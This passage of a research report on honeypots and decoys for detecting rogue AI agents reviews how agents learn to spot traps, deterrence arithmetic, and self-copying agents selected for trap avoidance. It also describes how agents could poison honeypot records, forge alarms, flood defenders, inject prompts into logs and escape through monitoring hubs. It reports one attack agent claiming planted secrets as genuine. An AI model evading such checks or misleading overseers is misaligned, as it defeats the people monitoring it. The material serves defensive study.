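*Say Shibboleth* cites an experiment in which changing one attack agent's prompt raised its rate of correctly identifying open-source honeypots from 19% to 97%. An operator may therefore be able to make an agent much harder to trap without training a new model. Anyone can study open-source honeypots in advance, so this result may not apply to private designs.

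Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect the ability to detect honeypots to spread faster among agents than among human intruders, who learn from one another slowly. Once someone adds a detection method to a popular agent framework, everyone who uses the framework has it, and a rogue agent could download the same framework.

Defenders can respond with custom decoys or close copies of real systems. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that defenders also have their own agents try to tell a decoy from the real system before deploying it. This test is especially useful because designers overlook details. Roh and colleagues found that names visible inside their isolated copy distinguished it from the real application, and that the attacker could have seen those names in seven runs.

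An agent can also be too suspicious. On the open internet, an agent that avoids a real machine by mistake loses little, because there are many others. On a private network with only a few useful machines, an agent that avoids everything suspicious may have nothing left to attack.

*Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) explores two-sided deception, in which defenders make decoys look like real machines and real machines look like decoys. Participants played a hacker trying to steal files from a network of 40 systems, with a penalty for attacking deceptive ones. If the disguise works, an agent avoids the real machine, which protects it but leaves no record of the agent there. The method is therefore better for protecting a target than for finding a rogue agent.

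An agent may recognise a trap and still act on it. According to Roh and colleagues, *Honeyquest for LLMs* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026) found that agents kept acting on false evidence even after naming the trap. The Honeyquest study used questionnaires, but Roh and colleagues saw similar behaviour in real attacks by ARTEX.

ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of the 110 valid runs with decoys. In 20 of those 30, it had found no working exploit, so a decoy alone had led to the false claim. In five of the 30, ARTEX identified something else as a decoy. In one run, it concluded that a leaked administrator password was a decoy because the login failed, then reported a planted key from the same file as real. Roh and colleagues did not determine the order in which ARTEX found such items, so they can't say how recognising one trap affected its trust in the next.

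Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. But the decoy system still greatly reduced the number of real applications the model compromised. An alarm triggered by contact can work even if the agent doesn't believe what it finds. Both attackers had instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts but no procedure for detecting deception, and an agent with one might do better.

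### Professionals who knew about the decoys

The most detailed evidence on how a warning affects intruders comes from a study of people. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the behaviour of 123 professional testers, whose job is to attack systems with the owner's permission. Each spent a day exploring an identical simulated network of 50 real machines. For 60 of the testers, the network also had 50 decoys, which answered scans like real machines but could not be broken into. The researchers told half of these 60 that there might be deception on the network.

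All 60 set off a decoy alarm before they reported breaking into any real machine. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe the result as 120 out of 120, but only 60 of the testers faced decoys. The warning changed how they behaved:

| Measure | Testers without a warning | Testers with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to the first decoy alarm | 20.6 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Average number of decoys selected as targets in the main attack tool | 1.7 | 3.4 |
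| Testers with at least one login attempt on a decoy | 22 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

The warning seems to have led some testers to look for the decoys, and one said afterwards that this had probably wasted a lot of time. Only one tester, who had received the warning, correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for fakes.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret the smaller number of logins as a sign that the warned testers made less progress. They see no evidence that these testers were avoiding the decoys, because the testers kept setting off alarms throughout the day. Still, the testers may have logged in less because they were more cautious. The warning led to more early alarms but fewer attempts to get inside, which is good for a decoy used only as an alarm but bad for a research decoy whose owner wants a long visit.

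The results apply best to decoys on private networks, where even a scan is suspicious. The exercise was also short compared with the testers' usual assignments, which more than half said last a week or longer. The testers faced no real consequences if caught. An AI agent told to avoid decoys may not be as curious about them as the testers were.

### Keeping traps secret or making them known

Text about honeypots can become training data for the agents the honeypots are meant to catch. In an online discussion of the threat-gauge proposal, one commenter argued that people could announce that they had built a trap but should share the details only in private. The proposal's author replied that public discussion would encourage more people to build traps, and that it might also make early rogue agents too cautious, so that they wasted resources looking for traps.

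Defenders can get much of both benefits by publicising that decoys exist while keeping their designs and locations secret. They can also keep building new ones. A model can't have learned in training about a decoy built afterwards, although an agent with web access might still find a description of it.

Known traps deter an agent only if it considers the risk too high. Suppose a share *q* of the resources that look useful are decoys. The agent gains *V* from a real resource and loses *L* if a decoy catches it. The average value of approaching one is

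(1 − q)V − qL,

which is positive only if

q < V / (V + L).

If the agent would lose nine times as much by being caught as it would gain from a real resource, it approaches only if fewer than 10% of the resources are decoys. This assumes that the agent weighs expected gain against expected loss, knows the share of decoys, can't tell decoys from real resources and gains nothing by staying away.

The last assumption matters a great deal. *Epistemic Traps* (2026), a theoretical paper that covers when an AI agent would find deception worthwhile, gives a more general threshold:

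(S − H) / (S − F),

where *S* is the value of succeeding, *F* the value of being caught and *H* the value of holding back. Take S = 1 and F = −9, as in the example above. If the agent has a safe alternative worth 0.5, the threshold falls to 5%. But an agent about to lose its only server might value holding back at −5, and it would accept a risk of up to 60%. Deterrence is therefore weakest against an agent desperate for computing power, the kind that decoy GPUs are meant to attract. It also does little to an agent with many copies, because losing one costs it almost nothing.

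In the paper's model, the agent acts on its own belief about the risk. An agent that thinks only 2% of resources are decoys will approach them even if the true share is 20%. Publicity might correct that belief, or even make the agent overestimate the danger.

An agent that can recognise decoys is also much harder to deter. Suppose 20% of resources are decoys, and the agent skips every decoy it recognises and never rejects a real resource. If it recognises 19% of the decoys, decoys still make up about 17% of the remaining resources. That is above the 10% threshold, so the agent stays away. If it recognises 97%, the share falls to 0.7% and it attacks. On these assumptions, an improvement as large as the one *Say Shibboleth* cites would undo the deterrent.

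Making 10% of the targets decoys is unrealistic on the open internet, where 175,000 real Ollama servers are exposed and defenders would need more than 19,000 convincing decoys. An AI laboratory could reach that share by placing one decoy among nine real weight files. If an agent then left all ten files alone, the laboratory might be content, but someone trying to find rogue agents would be worse off, because a deterred agent leaves no record.

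Another commenter on the threat-gauge proposal extended the idea to a superintelligent system, suggesting that it might show people some mercy as insurance against losing if it could never rule out that it was in a trap. By the same formula, a one-in-a-million chance of being caught would matter only if the loss was about a million times the gain. The proposal was meant for much weaker agents at an early stage.

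### False evidence and false alarms

An agent that knows it is inside a honeypot can mislead the owner. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a case, described by Palo Alto Networks, in which attackers fed the domain names of legitimate security companies into research honeypots. Other defenders then blocked those companies. A rogue agent could do the same to an organisation investigating it. It could also leave instructions from an invented operator, so that anyone reading the log would take it for an ordinary attack agent.

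A defender can reduce this risk by treating whatever a visitor leaves behind as unverified and, before blocking an address for long, looking for evidence from a source the visitor could not have influenced. A second honeypot may not be enough, because the same visitor could have given it the same false information. Networks that turn findings into protective rules within minutes, as Amazon's MadPot can, need to automate these checks.

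An attacker might also forge an alarm to get a legitimate client blocked. Ghifiardi tested a defence in the cloud. Software between the decoy and the gateway accepted alerts only from the decoy's verified address and digitally signed them. The gateway rejected alerts with invalid signatures, repeated alerts and alerts more than 30 seconds old. A forged alert from the attacking client failed. But a gateway that identifies clients by network address could still block innocent users, because many people can share one address.

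Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that an agent could flood honeypots with traffic so that the false alarms draw attention away from a real attack. They recommend using AI to sort security alerts in general, which would help with the volume. But a honeypot's records contain text that the visitor wrote, so a prompt injection in them could manipulate the model reading them, as happened in Shah's experiments with cloud logs. A model that sorts honeypot alerts should therefore have no tools that could do damage.

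### When the decoy becomes a way in

A decoy can give an intruder a route to real systems if it shares a network or passwords with them. The monitoring equipment can create the same danger. Ghifiardi found that a specially written web address could make the lab's monitoring hub contact other internal machines. The network settings also didn't reliably block the hub's outside connections. Ghifiardi fixed both problems, though in the cloud set-up the hub could still look up outside internet addresses. Neither problem affected the gateway that blocked attackers.

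An owner can test whether a honeypot is isolated. Before each set of ARTEX runs, Roh and colleagues confirmed that the agent could not reach outside hosts and that its blocked attempts appeared in a log. They allowed one connection, to the model provider, because the agent needed its model. A honeypot owner could run a similar check on the decoy and its monitoring tools, and repeat it after every change. The check is especially important for decoys with real processors, because a rogue agent that escaped could gain both computing power and a route to more machines.

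Even a secure decoy can cost more than it is worth. If it costs $100,000 a year and has a 1% annual chance of revealing a serious intrusion, the warning has to prevent at least $10 million in damage to cover the cost. More elaborate decoys don't always help. Roh and colleagues saw no clear benefit from their expanded version, whose language model typically cost almost $2 per run. A sensible owner would start with cheap decoys and replace any that agents learn to recognise in testing.

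### Careless agents are caught first

Decoys catch careless agents more easily than careful ones, so hits can fall while the number of agents rises. Suppose each careless agent has a 30% chance of leaving a recognisable hit during a year, and each careful agent has a 3% chance:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Careless agents | 800 | 400 |
| Careful agents | 200 | 1,600 |
| Expected hits from careless agents | 240 | 120 |
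| Expected hits from careful agents | 6 | 48 |
| Total expected hits | 246 | 168 |

The number of agents doubles, but hits fall by about a third. The records also underrepresent careful agents, who make up 80% of the population in the second year but account for only 29% of the hits. A defender who based new decoys on these records would design them mostly for careless agents.

Traps can also miss very weak agents. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, none of the five attacking agents lost its access through the decoys, because all five ran out of time. Hits might therefore rise at first as agents improve and more of them can reach the bait, then fall as they learn to avoid it.

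Regular tests with known agents would help a defender interpret the change. If a defender sent a realistic mix of test agents to the decoys in the second year of this example, about 8.4% of the agents would leave a hit. Dividing that year's 168 hits by 8.4% gives the true total of 2,000 agents. In practice, nobody knows what a realistic mix would be, and the agents a defender can test may be less careful than those that avoid the traps.

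If defenders shut down every agent they catch, the survivors will tend to be those that avoid decoys, and copies of those agents will usually avoid decoys too. A population of self-copying agents could therefore become harder to trap even if no individual agent learned anything new.
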